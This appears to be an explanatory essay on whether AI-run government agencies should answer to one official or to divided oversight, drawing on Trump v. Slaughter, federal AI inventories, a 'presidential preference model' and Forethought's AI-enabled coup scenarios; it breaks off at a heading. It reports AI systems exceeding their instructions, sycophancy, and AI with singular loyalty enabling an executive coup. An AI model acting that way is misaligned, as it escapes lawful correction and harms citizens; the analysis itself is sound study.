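# Unified Control or Divided Oversight of AI-Run Government Agencies

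## How governments control agencies, and what changes when AI does the work

An AI-run agency is a government body in which AI systems, rather than human staff, make or prepare most decisions. As of October 2026, there is no public evidence that any US agency fits this description, though federal agencies report thousands of narrower uses of AI. Lawyers, political scientists and AI safety researchers have already begun to argue about who should direct such an agency, because the usual answer (a chain of officials, each with a boss) depends on officials doing the work.

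Under *unified control*, one official or office can direct an agency and settle conflicting instructions. Under *divided oversight*, separate bodies can approve, inspect, block or reverse what the agency does. Unified control makes it easier to notice and correct an agency that has strayed from its instructions, but it also lets one person direct a large part of the state without much human cooperation.

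The standard vocabulary comes from economics. A *principal* gives authority and instructions, and an *agent* acts on them. (In computing, an "AI agent" is instead software that carries out a task of many steps with little supervision.) A government agency is an agent, and it usually knows more about its subject than its principals do. The legal scholar Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, pairs this "information asymmetry" with "preference divergence", in which the agency comes to want something other than its public purpose. An agency *drifts* when its conduct moves away from what its lawful principals want. An American agency has *multiple principals*, such as the president, Congress and the courts, each with a claim to direct or correct it. When they disagree, conduct that satisfies one of them is drift to another.

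### One order, two principals

A hypothetical agency pays disability benefits to two million people. AI systems read the applications, compare them with wage and medical records, decide who qualifies and release the money. A few hundred employees keep the systems running. The president orders the agency to suspend payments to every recipient whose records contain an unexplained mismatch. A legislative committee objects that the order violates the statute, which allows the agency to suspend a payment only after a hearing.

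Suppose that only the president can instruct the system. On Monday evening a technician changes the instructions on the president's orders, and on Tuesday the payments stop. The committee can summon officials and threaten next year's budget, and recipients can sue, but the payments don't resume until a judge steps in or the president gives way. Meanwhile, recipients' rent falls due. The arrangement looks far better if a faulty software update caused the suspensions, because the president could end them in an evening, and voters would know whom to blame if they continued.

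If the president and the committee can both instruct the system, their orders may contradict each other. If the latest order prevails, payments stop and restart with each new one. If the system halts when orders conflict, it also stops deciding claims from new applicants, who aren't part of the dispute. If engineers wrote a rule in advance for whose orders take priority, they settled a constitutional dispute, perhaps without noticing. A milder design lets the committee block orders but not issue them. Recipients then keep getting paid while the lawyers argue, but so does any fraud ring the president was trying to stop.

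American law follows neither design. A congressional committee cannot command an agency. Congress as a whole binds agencies through statutes, and courts decide what those statutes mean. The United States has scattered, partial controls over agencies, and most of them are slow.

| Means of control | Who holds it in the United States | Use in the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The president nominates senior officials; the Senate confirms many of them | Choose an agency head who favors or opposes the suspensions |
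| Removal | The president, with a freer hand since *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) | Dismiss a head who will not carry out the order |
| Budget | Congress appropriates money; the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, supervises spending | Forbid spending on the suspensions |
| Statutes | Congress, subject to the president's veto | Rewrite or spell out the hearing requirement |
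| Procedures | Congress sets them, chiefly in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946; courts enforce them | Make the agency publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons |
| Courts | Federal judges, once someone with a legal stake sues | Halt the suspensions |
| Inspection | Inspectors general, who report to the agency head and to Congress; the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress | Open the files and publish what went wrong |

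Procedures make up for what outsiders do not know. A judge who cannot tell whether a medical standard is right can still check whether the agency gave its true reasons and considered the whole record. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) shows how long this can take with the example of a federal air-quality standard for fine particles. Officials took three years to change one number, worked through 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. Overseers need what Caputo calls "scrutability", the ability to understand the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. Giving a president sole command of the benefits system makes it clear who is responsible, but does not explain why a model cut off a particular recipient.

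### What changes when software does the work

A large order, such as stopping two million payments, used to require thousands of employees to act. Some of them would stall or ask a lawyer, which served as a check. In an AI-run agency, the same order needs only a handful of people. The federal workforce is already shrinking for other reasons. Caputo (2026) lists large reductions in force and the reclassification of career officials so that superiors can dismiss them at will. Cuts also affect safeguards such as keeping a human "in the loop" to check what the AI produces before it takes effect. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture called this "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026).

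Speed is a separate problem, because oversight offices tend to review a project only at fixed moments. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials, who said that data-protection and security units could veto a project but that there was little ongoing scrutiny once it was approved. Because AI agents act constantly and across departments, the researchers propose moving much of the supervision into the offices that use the agents, with some central coordination. Six interviews in one country are thin evidence, but the benefits agency could clearly suspend everyone on its rolls between one scheduled review and the next.

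Human caseworkers make different mistakes, so when the Ohio office denies the kinds of claims that the Oregon office grants, somebody may notice. If both offices run the same model, they can make the same mistake, and comparing their decisions won't expose it. But testers can run a model through thousands of trial cases before release, which nobody can do with a workforce, and Caputo points out that once people find a problem in an algorithm, they can sometimes correct it in ways that might not work with humans.

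Shared software also lets one person change every worker's instructions at once. A new policy for human staff passes through memos, managers and training sessions, where many people see it, but a new policy for a model may be a few lines of text. This raises the question of whether such an edit is a change of rule, which could require notice and public comment, or maintenance. Caputo's 2026 article proposes that the law specify when updating a system amounts to amending the rule it applies, and that agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. The dossier would at least let a judge see which instructions were in force when, for example, a person's payments stopped.

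A payments officer who knowingly breaks the law also risks dismissal and sometimes prosecution. Nobody can prosecute a model, so liability falls on whoever gave the order and whoever set up the system, a smaller group further removed from individual cases. Employees also leak to inspectors, congressional staff and reporters. Unless designers build a similar outlet into the software, overseers depend on stored prompts and logs, which may be incomplete. According to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, the National Archives told agencies that using AI does not by itself create a federal record. Agencies should keep AI results that they rely on in decisions, but each agency judges what counts as a record.

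### What federal agencies use AI for so far

In April 2025, OMB director Vought ordered agencies, including independent regulators, to adopt AI faster. His order, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), told them to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and name chief AI officers. It also set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. AI that decides eligibility for government benefits is presumed to be high-impact. The agency must test such a system before deployment, get a review from someone inside the agency who did not develop it, record the signature of the person who accepts the risk, and offer affected people human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Small pilots are exempt, and a chief AI officer can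 waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

All of these safeguards are within the executive branch. OMB writes the rules and is the only office to which agencies must report their AI uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The resulting inventory, which OMB last updated on April 14, 2026, lists 3,611 uses. Of these, 445 are high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

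The safer figure for federal AI uses deployed or in pilot is 1,480. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file, lists 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 uses still in development or acquisition and 314 retired. The other 338 entries show no stage. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number deployed or in pilot at 1,818, which looks too high because it equals the 1,480 plus the 338 unlabeled entries.

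Growth figures also need care because they start from different counts for 2024. GovExec gives a rise of 105 percent since 2024, from a base of 1,757 uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69 percent, which implies a base of about 2,130. Martorana (2025), the federal chief information officer at the time, announced "more than 1,700" uses in *AI in Action* in January 2025. That fits the lower base, so agencies probably added entries afterwards. Some of the rise also comes from changes in what agencies report. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had begun to include research projects it had not reported before.

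The inventory also omits the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which are exempt, and Brookings notes that it doesn't include AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting effort. It also goes out of date quickly. The FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026, and its chief AI officer later told a conference that it had 139 approved ones, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

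None of these totals shows how much people still decide. In much of the federal government's use of AI, software drafts or summarizes and an employee makes the decision. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allows agencies to report such office uses collectively, such as sorting email, writing first drafts and generating code.

In an automated decision, the system's output determines the outcome, even if somebody signs it afterwards. Brookings counts 17 AI uses that support service delivery and benefits processing at the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits. These are the closest real counterparts to the invented agency, but the category does not separate systems that decide claims from systems that handle paperwork. The public descriptions may not help much in telling them apart. Sanders and Schneier (2026) complain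 in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* that these descriptions are typically one sentence long.

Agencies can also argue that a particular use of AI is not high-impact. They determined this for 110 uses that OMB's categories presume to be high-impact, many of them arguing that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. The Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter described that test to FedScoop as "extremely narrow". On paper, a reviewer who approves four hundred AI recommendations a day still makes the decisions. Vought's list of presumed high-impact purposes includes pre-employment screening, but the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

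AI agents go further and carry out the steps themselves. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) describes agents that help Food and Drug Administration staff with pre-market reviews, collect patient information at a Veterans Affairs contact center, and process requests at the tax service, including in its Office of Appeals. An executive at Salesforce, the vendor that supplies the tax service's agents, said they will not disburse funds or make final decisions. In a survey sponsored by another vendor, ServiceNow, 15 percent of federal technology executives said their agencies had implemented agentic AI.

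The right to appeal is probably the safeguard that matters most to a benefits recipient, but agencies' record on appeals is poor. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the minimum practices to high-impact uses or stop using them. In AI Analytics' count, 16 of the 445 high-impact uses have an established appeal process and 78 have one in progress. For 317, the agency gave no answer, so the process may be missing or only undocumented. Sanders and Schneier describe a stricter French law, in place since 2016, under which people affected by automated administrative decisions must be notified and can appeal to a human.

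Some agencies already use AI to align their work with the president's orders. FedScoop reports that the Administration for Children and Families, which runs federal family programs, has two tools that search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with executive orders against diversity programs. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has suggested using AI more widely to keep management "consistent with presidential direction and presidential intent". Sanders and Schneier treat concern about the grant tool as concern about the policy itself, since agencies are supposed to comply with executive orders. That is fair when the order is lawful. In the benefits case, however, the committee disputes whether the order is lawful, and a tool that checks only for agreement with the president would not flag the suspensions.

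## The case for one clear line of authority

If a president and a legislative committee can both instruct the benefits system, each can blame the other for whatever it does. Alexander Hamilton made this complaint about divided executives in 1788, in *Federalist* No. 70, one of the essays urging Americans to adopt the proposed Constitution. In nearly every state at the time, the governor needed a council's consent to act. Hamilton wanted a single president, partly because one person could act with more "energy", by which he meant vigor, speed and secrecy. He also thought that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because its members accuse one another and the public can't tell whom to punish. Chief Justice Roberts relied on these passages in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruling that gave presidents more power to fire agency heads.

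Hamilton's aims conflict where secrecy is concerned. He relied on public opinion and people's ability to discover misconduct to keep a single executive honest, but neither does much to check conduct the public never sees.

In 1937 the Brownlow Committee, which President Franklin Roosevelt had appointed, used the argument against independent regulators. Congress had by then set up about a dozen agencies outside the president's direct control. The committee called them a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government and a "haphazard deposit of irresponsible agencies and uncoordinated powers". Roosevelt had his own reason to agree, because two years earlier the Supreme Court had ruled in *Humphrey's Executor* that he could not fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission for political reasons.

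Elena Kagan, then a legal scholar, wrote in her 2001 article "Presidential Administration" that shielding an agency from the president does not take it out of politics, because it tends to increase Congress's authority over the agency. Roberts quoted this in 2026, when Kagan, now a justice, was on the other side of the case. She had written in an earlier dissent that a "wealth of features" besides the power to fire determines how responsive an agency is to the president. A person can want presidents to direct agencies and still think Congress may limit their power to fire people.

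### What the Supreme Court decided in June 2026

In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the FTC, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. The statute allowed him to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He alleged none of these and told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued to get her job back. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

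The majority adopted much of the *unitary executive theory*, the view that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution puts executive power in one person, who must see that officials carry out the laws faithfully. One person can't do all that work, so officers do it for him, using his power. He must be able to fire them at will, because otherwise they could use his power against his wishes while he took the blame. Roberts found support in a 1789 debate in which James Madison described a "chain of dependence" that runs from the lowest officers up to the president and from him to the community. Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, people know whom to blame and whom to fire.

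Supporters of the ruling also think independent commissioners had too much power. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, complains that they could set policy, prosecute violations and judge disputes with "no meaningful check". This overstates the case, because courts could overturn their decisions, Congress controlled their funding, and the president chose the FTC's chair.

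Justice Sotomayor, in a dissent joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, accepted that accountability matters but thought the Constitution also protects continuity and impartiality. She pointed out that presidents could already influence the FTC through its budget and dismiss commissioners who did their jobs badly. She wrote that nobody could seriously doubt that the agency's priorities had shifted between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations. If she is right, elections were already changing the agency's direction, and the majority's rule adds less accountability than Roberts suggests.

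Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the result. Congress had given independent agencies the power to write rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, possibly because it thought no president would control them, and now a president does. Gorsuch wrote that a company that has displeased the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, only to face a hostile new rule from another and an in-house trial at a third. Congress can't easily take these powers back, because a president can veto the attempt. Gorsuch would keep the single line of command and have the courts return lawmaking to Congress and judging to the judiciary. The same worry would apply to the benefits agency, because it judges claims as well as paying them.

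On the same day, the Court protected Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, which sets US monetary policy. The president had tried to fire her over mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before her appointment. The justices voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* to leave in place an order that keeps her in office while her lawsuit continues, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026). Roberts wrote this opinion too, and kept it narrow. The statute allows dismissal only "for cause", and he thought the government unlikely to show that it could fire her without first letting her respond. The justices did not decide whether the allegations would justify firing her.

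Roberts left open an exception for the Federal Reserve in *Slaughter* as well, reasoning that it may follow in the tradition of two early national banks that presidents did not fully control. Sotomayor asked why fear of political interference should protect only monetary policy. History may be a good enough answer in constitutional law, but anyone designing an AI-run agency would need a better one, because officials also do harm when they manipulate disability payments or air-safety inspections to win elections.

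*Slaughter* would let the president fire a head of the benefits agency who refused to enter the new instructions, though the case concerns firing people rather than instructing software. It is less clear whether he could also fire the technicians below her. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language on subordinates is "extraordinarily broad", although older precedents still protect many federal workers. In an agency where perhaps ten of two hundred employees can change the model's instructions, control would depend on whether the president could fire those ten. Roberts also wrote that the president "is not all powerful", and he cited the 1952 case in which the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. The statute that requires a hearing before the agency suspends a payment would still bind the president.

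### What AI adds to the argument

Hamilton and Roberts wrote about human officials. To extend their case to an AI-run agency, a defender of unified control has to add claims about software. These claims rest on reasoning, since no such agency exists to test them on.

*Conflicting instructions leave the system to choose.* When the president and the committee give the benefits system contradictory orders, its design or training determines which it follows, perhaps in a way that no elected official chose. A single director removes that conflict. A written ranking that puts court orders above statutes and statutes above the president's instructions also removes it, while leaving several authorities in place. Even a sole director can give contradictory orders. If a president tells the system to stop all fraud and never to cut off a deserving recipient, no model can fully achieve both, and the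 system will trade one goal off against the other.

*One official can take the blame.* This claim gets stronger as agencies lose staff, because there are fewer other people to blame. If the logs are complete, they show who changed the instructions and when. A president might still claim not to have known what the model was doing. But Roberts wrote in his opinion, in a passage about early federal boards, that a president who could remove officials and chooses to keep them is responsible for their conduct. By the same logic, a president who keeps a faulty model running is responsible for its mistakes.

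*One authority can correct or stop a faulty system quickly.* A president with sole command could undo a faulty update to the benefits system in an evening, while a five-member board might need longer just to assemble a quorum. But an agency could give several people the power to stop a system and only one the power to direct it. Sole command also speeds up bad orders as much as good corrections. And a correction works only if the system obeys it, but AI systems have sometimes exceeded their instructions.

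*Voters can replace that official.* They can do so only every four years, and they can punish a second-term president only through his party, because the Constitution bars him from running again. A recipient whose payments stop in the February after an election must wait nearly four years for the next one. Elections also work best on failures that everyone notices. A president would probably lose votes over two million missing payments, but probably not over a model that wrongly rejects one claim in two hundred, even though it would harm thousands of people.

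I would put most weight on blame and quick correction here.

 Both concern what happens after something has gone wrong, and both would survive an arrangement in which other bodies could block an order beforehand.

### How a presidential preference model would work

A president with full legal control of the executive branch still has to find out what it is doing. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that practical limits have always restrained presidents more than legal ones. The executive branch has nearly three million employees, and even a diligent president can follow only perhaps twenty or thirty issues. Rozenshtein describes how AI could remove that limit. He means it as a warning, but it is also the most detailed account of what full presidential control would involve.

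The tool is a *presidential preference model*, an AI system trained to predict what a president would want and to apply that prediction across agencies. Rozenshtein nicknames it "TrumpGPT". Developers would train it on the president's speeches, campaign statements, executive orders and social media posts, and keep adding new ones. Presidents change their minds, so recent statements would count for more than old ones.

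Agencies would then send their memos, meeting agendas and recommendations through the model, which would check them against the president's predicted preferences. In an interview with Goldsmith in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Rozenshtein called it an "oracle" that career officials would have to consult before adopting a policy. At present, these officials settle most questions among themselves, and only the hardest reach the White House.

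The president has never thought about most of those questions, so the model would have to extrapolate. It might draw on what he has said about energy for a rule on wetlands permits, and on his farm policy for guidance on organic food labels. To catch errors, a White House aide would regularly pick some recent decisions, ask the president whether he agreed with them and use his answers to adjust the model.

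Suppose the benefits agency adopts such a model. A recipient's file contains an unexplained mismatch because a former employer misreported her wages. The president has denounced benefit fraud in dozens of speeches but never mentioned payroll mistakes. The model predicts that he would want her payments suspended, and the agency suspends them. If he had read the file, he might have told the agency to pay her and fix the record. He will learn of the case only if the aide happens to pick it.

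Rozenshtein guesses that decisions about individual cases make up 99 percent of the executive branch's work by volume, and thinks they would be the easiest to control in this way. A model could score every asylum application, he told Goldsmith, and a president could set it anywhere from refusing everyone to admitting nearly everyone. Goldsmith doubted that the government had the competence to build a presidential oracle within three to five years. Rozenshtein largely agreed about a system covering the whole government, but said that even a 10 percent increase in the president's power would matter a great deal.

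Neither claimed that any administration had built one. The federal tools that search grants and job descriptions for conflicts with executive orders are narrower, because they compare documents with orders the president has actually signed.

Rozenshtein's early example of AI-assisted control is a review of federal employees' emails in 2025. That January, the administration sent staff a message titled "Fork in the Road", which he described as telling them either to return to the office, accept downsizing and pledge loyalty, or to take a deferred resignation. He said in his lecture that the Department of Government Efficiency classified the replies using Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released for others to run. A later email asked employees what they had accomplished that week, and he said the department used AI to judge whether their work was "mission critical".

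His own accounts differ. In the interview he connected Llama 2 with the weekly accomplishments instead, said he was relying on press reports and admitted he did not know how far the review had got. The episode is therefore weak evidence for a presidential preference model, since at most software sorted employees' answers for officials to use. Rozenshtein argues that a model able to judge whether work is critical could also look for loyalty or dissent. That is plausible, but he gives no evidence that anyone used it that way.

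### Would the president really be deciding?

Rozenshtein bases the democratic argument for the model on Supreme Court opinions. The Court has stressed that the president and vice president are the only officials the whole nation elects. If that gives the president a special right to direct the executive branch, a system that applied his preferences to millions of decisions should be the height of democratic accountability. Rozenshtein considers this conclusion absurd and hopes it will make people doubt the premise, but a committed defender of presidential control could accept the conclusion.

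But predicting a decision is not the same as making it, and sometimes there may be no settled preference to predict. Goldsmith cited a US attack on an alleged drug boat in September 2025, in which the military struck a second time. Trump later said that he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein guessed that the president would have ordered it, provided it brought no bad publicity. A model trained on Trump's speeches might have made the same guess. It is hard to say whether the answer he would have given that day or the one he gave reporters afterwards should count as his preference.

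Rozenshtein replies that the model only has to do better than people. A caseworker who suspends a payment today is also guessing at what her superiors want, and nobody claims that the president decided the case. This is a good answer for routine work, but it does not cover decisions that the law reserves to the president personally. DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that, according to Justice Department lawyers, only the president may decide whether to approve a bill. He also asks whether a president who habitually defers to a model has abandoned his constitutional duty to exercise judgment. The comparison with staff also doesn't help where Congress has prescribed how an official must decide. If a statute entitles a recipient to a hearing, an official does not provide one by merely looking up the president's predicted preference.

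A preference model could also weaken the accountability that justifies unified control. At the Constitutional Convention, Charles Pinckney warned that an able council would thwart a president, while behind a weak one he would "shelter himself under their sanction". A preference model is like a very weak council, because it is designed to match the president's views. When a decision turns out badly, he can say that the model predicted his views wrongly.

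Goldsmith was more concerned about lost advice. When officials from different departments argue over a proposal, they bring up facts the president did not know, and he may change his mind. A model trained on his past statements has no access to arguments he has not yet heard. Staff may also stop writing memos they expect the model to reject, so the president would never learn what he was missing. Rozenshtein answered that whether the government needs human deliberation is an empirical question, and that people have repeatedly underestimated what AI can do. That is a fair warning against complacency, but it is no reason to remove the deliberation before someone has tested whether the government needs it.

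Goldsmith suggested using several oracles. A president could have one trained on the judgment of a defense secretary he trusts, and that secretary could delegate to subordinates with more expertise. Rozenshtein agreed, and both thought this might increase presidential control, since the president would get better decisions from people he had chosen. It would also bring back some of the old problem, because the secretary's preferences are not the president's.

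DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, expects information to flow the other way, with presidents relying on a single model in the Oval Office that gathers material from across the government and helps them decide. Separate AI agents might cover defense, diplomacy and finance, or handle briefings, legal analysis and criticism of plans. This would address the problem of unheard facts better than a model that only sends preferences downward. DiNapoli warns that sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, could create an echo chamber around the president. Even with excellent briefings, a president would still have to leave nearly all individual cases to others.

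The sampling step shows how little one person can supervise. Suppose the president reviews twenty randomly chosen benefits decisions from one agency every week and recognizes every mistake he sees. If the model gets one case in a hundred wrong, he has about an 80 percent chance of seeing an error within two months. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, which means 2,000 of the agency's two million recipients, he has about a one in three chance of seeing no errors in a whole year. Rozenshtein puts the number of federal agencies at 400, and if the president spread his twenty cases a week evenly among them, he would see only two or three cases a year from each.

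Defenders can fairly point out that no president reviews twenty disability claims a week now. Aides could also check far larger samples and look for unusual patterns, and testers could try out the model before release. These measures would catch many more errors, but aides and testers would then decide what counts as an error, using their own idea of what the president wants, and unelected people would again stand between voters and the decision.

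Goldsmith raised the remaining defense by asking Rozenshtein why the arrangement should be called a dictatorship if voters choose the president and the AI obeys the law. Rozenshtein replied that this defense depends heavily on the AI obeying the law, and that nobody is sure how to build a system that does or whether Congress would manage to require one. He would rather keep some of the bureaucratic friction that a preference model is meant to remove.

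## The case for keeping oversight divided

Rozenshtein, a former junior lawyer at the Justice Department, asked in his lecture whether the friction from slow, independent-minded staff might be "a feature, not a bug". Supporters of the unitary executive treat it as a malfunction. He also asked whether professional independence and expert dissent protect the country from tyranny. The idea that a government needs built-in resistance is much older than the federal bureaucracy.

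### Madison and Weber on independent officials

The classic argument for dividing power is Madison's *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788. Madison wrote that a government must be able to control the people it governs and must then control itself. He thought elections were the main safeguard but that experience had shown a need for "auxiliary precautions". He proposed giving officeholders both the legal means and a personal motive to resist intrusions by other branches, since a legislator who defends the legislature's powers also defends his own importance. He also wanted each branch to have little say over the appointment or pay of the others, because a judge whose salary depended on Congress would be independent in name only.

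Defenders of unified control can accept all of this. Madison was mainly describing checks between branches, and he thought the executive might need strengthening against the legislature. Hamilton, who argued for a single energetic president, even claimed to have written the essay. But Madison also saw the same method used in lower offices, where the aim was to arrange them so "that each may be a check on the other".

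The benefits agency would fit that pattern if one official approved suspensions, another released the money and an inspector read the files. Each would have a job and a reputation to protect. If copies of one model did all three jobs, the offices would still appear on the organization chart, but no one in them would have a job or reputation to protect.

The German sociologist Max Weber explained why officials might have some independence even within a single hierarchy. In his early twentieth-century essay *Bureaucracy*, a modern official owes loyalty to the purpose of the office, whereas a feudal vassal owed it to a person. In return, the official gets a secure living, and protection from arbitrary dismissal helps keep the work impersonal. A superior supervises the lower offices but cannot simply take over their business. An agency with the power to regulate by decree is supposed to make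 general rules, not issue a separate command for each case. A presidential preference model would extend the president's influence to those individual cases.

Weber also thought that any political master, whether a president, a parliament or the people, is a "dilettante" compared with trained officials. He had reservations about this. Bureaucracies hide what they know from critics, he wrote, and when the public interest is unclear, they usually drift toward whatever serves officials' own interest in power.

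*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) cites Weber for the view that officials' partial independence is a structural feature of modern government. Weber's essay only partly supports this view. He described the individual official as a small cog in a machine that only the people at the top can start or stop. He wrote that an occupying enemy needs to change only the top officials, and the rest will carry on. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised that the ministers he had trained to depend on him kept working undisturbed.

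Weber also warned against assuming that people have power because a system depends on them, since slave economies depended on slaves. New technology could weaken officials further. In Persia, telegraph staff had instructions to report provincial events directly to the Shah, bypassing local authorities.

### Why leaders need other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the premise that running a state takes many people. Even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Those people can refuse, leak or strike, and a leader who expects that will probably hold back some orders.

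An illegal order is more likely to be exposed when more people must help carry it out. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them has a one in 500 chance of exposing it. If the order requires 2,000 caseworkers, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 98 percent. If it requires only ten technicians, the chance is about 2 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they do not, because one dismissal can silence a whole office and one refusal can encourage others. A president would also choose ten technicians who seemed unlikely to expose the order.

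Dependence on people has not been enough alone to prevent coups. Forethought notes that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, and all of their leaders needed human help. According to the report, coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. The protection therefore comes from what staff are loyal to, as Weber's account would suggest, and having many staff makes it harder for a leader to get around them.

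Automation could remove both protections. An AI system has *singular loyalty* if it puts the orders of one person or a small group above the law and other authorities. A leader with a workforce of such systems would not have to persuade or pay anyone. Strikes would be much less effective because software could do the strikers' work. Allies would also lose their influence over the leader, who could replace them after taking power.

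Forethought expects public pressure for AI systems that follow the law, especially in government and the armed forces, so it does not think these systems will be slavishly loyal by default. O'Keefe and colleagues are more pessimistic and expect developers to optimize government systems for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. The two views are closer than they seem, because Forethought also thinks that leaders who push hard for obedience may get it.

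A president could have ordinary reasons to push for unified control of AI-run agencies. If he wants his program carried out, he will prefer software that does as he says, whether or not he thinks of seizing power. His demand will sound reasonable because he has legal authority over the executive branch.

"Obey the president" is much easier to specify than a design that balances laws, orders, professional norms and morality, which often conflict. For the second design, someone would have to decide how much legal risk a system should accept, what it should do when a court and a president disagree about the law, and how it should act when it lacks the facts to judge. In a war or a pandemic, officials may deploy systems before anyone has examined these choices.

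The same dependence on people restrains courts and committees. Forethought gives the example of a supreme court that baselessly claims the powers of the president and the legislature. The court would probably fail today because the military would be unlikely to support it, but it might succeed if every government system deferred completely to it. Moving sole command from the president to a panel of judges would therefore still leave the risk of a power grab.

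### A president automates the executive branch

Forethought illustrates the danger with an invented scenario in which a popular president announces that AI systems will take over work throughout the executive branch. He demands that the systems put his directives first and include only minimal checks for legal compliance.

In the scenario, officials resign and the press protests. Mass resignations might leave the president's orders undone in an agency run by people, but here software takes over the empty posts, so the resignations mostly just remove people he would otherwise have had to fire. The courts could still stop him, but judges under pressure from the president make the controversial decision to let the plan go ahead.

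Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. According to Forethought, cheap AI labor could let a president use these powers to enforce laws selectively against his opponents and expand surveillance. Forethought worries most about AI systems loyal to the president in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. This could end in an "executive coup", in which a head of state removes the limits on his power from inside the political system.

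People cause much of the damage in this story. The judges give way before the systems are in place, and Congress, which controls the money to buy the systems, does not appear. A president who can intimidate the courts is already dangerous with a human staff, but he would still need thousands of people to carry out his later orders, and some of them might change their minds. Once the agencies were automated, he would not need those people, so a failure by the courts would be harder to reverse.

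The scenario also assumes major advances in AI. The report as a whole concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as public administration, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can do physical work through robots. It estimates that companies could afford to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. When Forethought published the report in April 2025, it said such systems were far beyond existing AI, though many researchers and industry leaders thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

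Taking over an office with AI requires less advanced technology than taking over an army, because it doesn't involve robot soldiers. Rozenshtein argues that AI could concentrate presidential power without reaching human-level general intelligence, and O'Keefe and colleagues think that existing systems or those in development could create many of the risks they describe. Neither claim shows that an agency could run properly after losing most of its staff. If a president automated a benefits agency too early, it might obey him but send payments to the wrong people.

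### What disappears along with the staff

O'Keefe and colleagues do not oppose AI in government, and some of them want a lot of it. They accept that helping a president carry out his policies has real benefits, and that reasonable people disagree about how much friction is healthy. But they worry that American checks and balances may depend on human staff in ways nobody wrote down. They identify four losses.

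*Resistance to unlawful orders.* The law protects federal employees from punishment at work for refusing an illegal order, and a later president's prosecutors may charge those who obey one. Employees also have their own moral and political commitments. A caseworker whose boss tells her to suspend a payment without the required hearing has several reasons to refuse, even if she voted for the president. An AI system has none of these reasons unless someone builds in a substitute.

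*Disclosure.* Employees and soldiers helped expose the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and the surveillance programs that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Developers will build government AI to protect official secrets, so by default it will not report abuses to outsiders. O'Keefe and colleagues add that officials may therefore give AI their most controversial work. Even if an agency automated only a tenth of its work, it could lose most of its potential whistleblowers if that tenth included everything its leaders wanted to hide.

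Divided oversight can give courts time to act. A judge can block an unlawful action only if somebody sues before it is over. Afterwards, people have to seek compensation, which is harder to get from the federal government and may not repair the harm. In the benefits case, a court can restore the missing payments, but it cannot easily return an apartment that a recipient lost while waiting for them.

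Secret operations by AI systems undermine the argument that unified control tells voters whom to blame. People can usually confirm that a person who confronts them is a federal officer, although some immigration agents now wear masks. Online, an AI system could act without revealing that it works for the government. The researchers' example is the hacking of a rival politician. This matters less for the benefits agency, which sends its letters under its own name.

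### Refusing an illegal order and obstructing a lawful one

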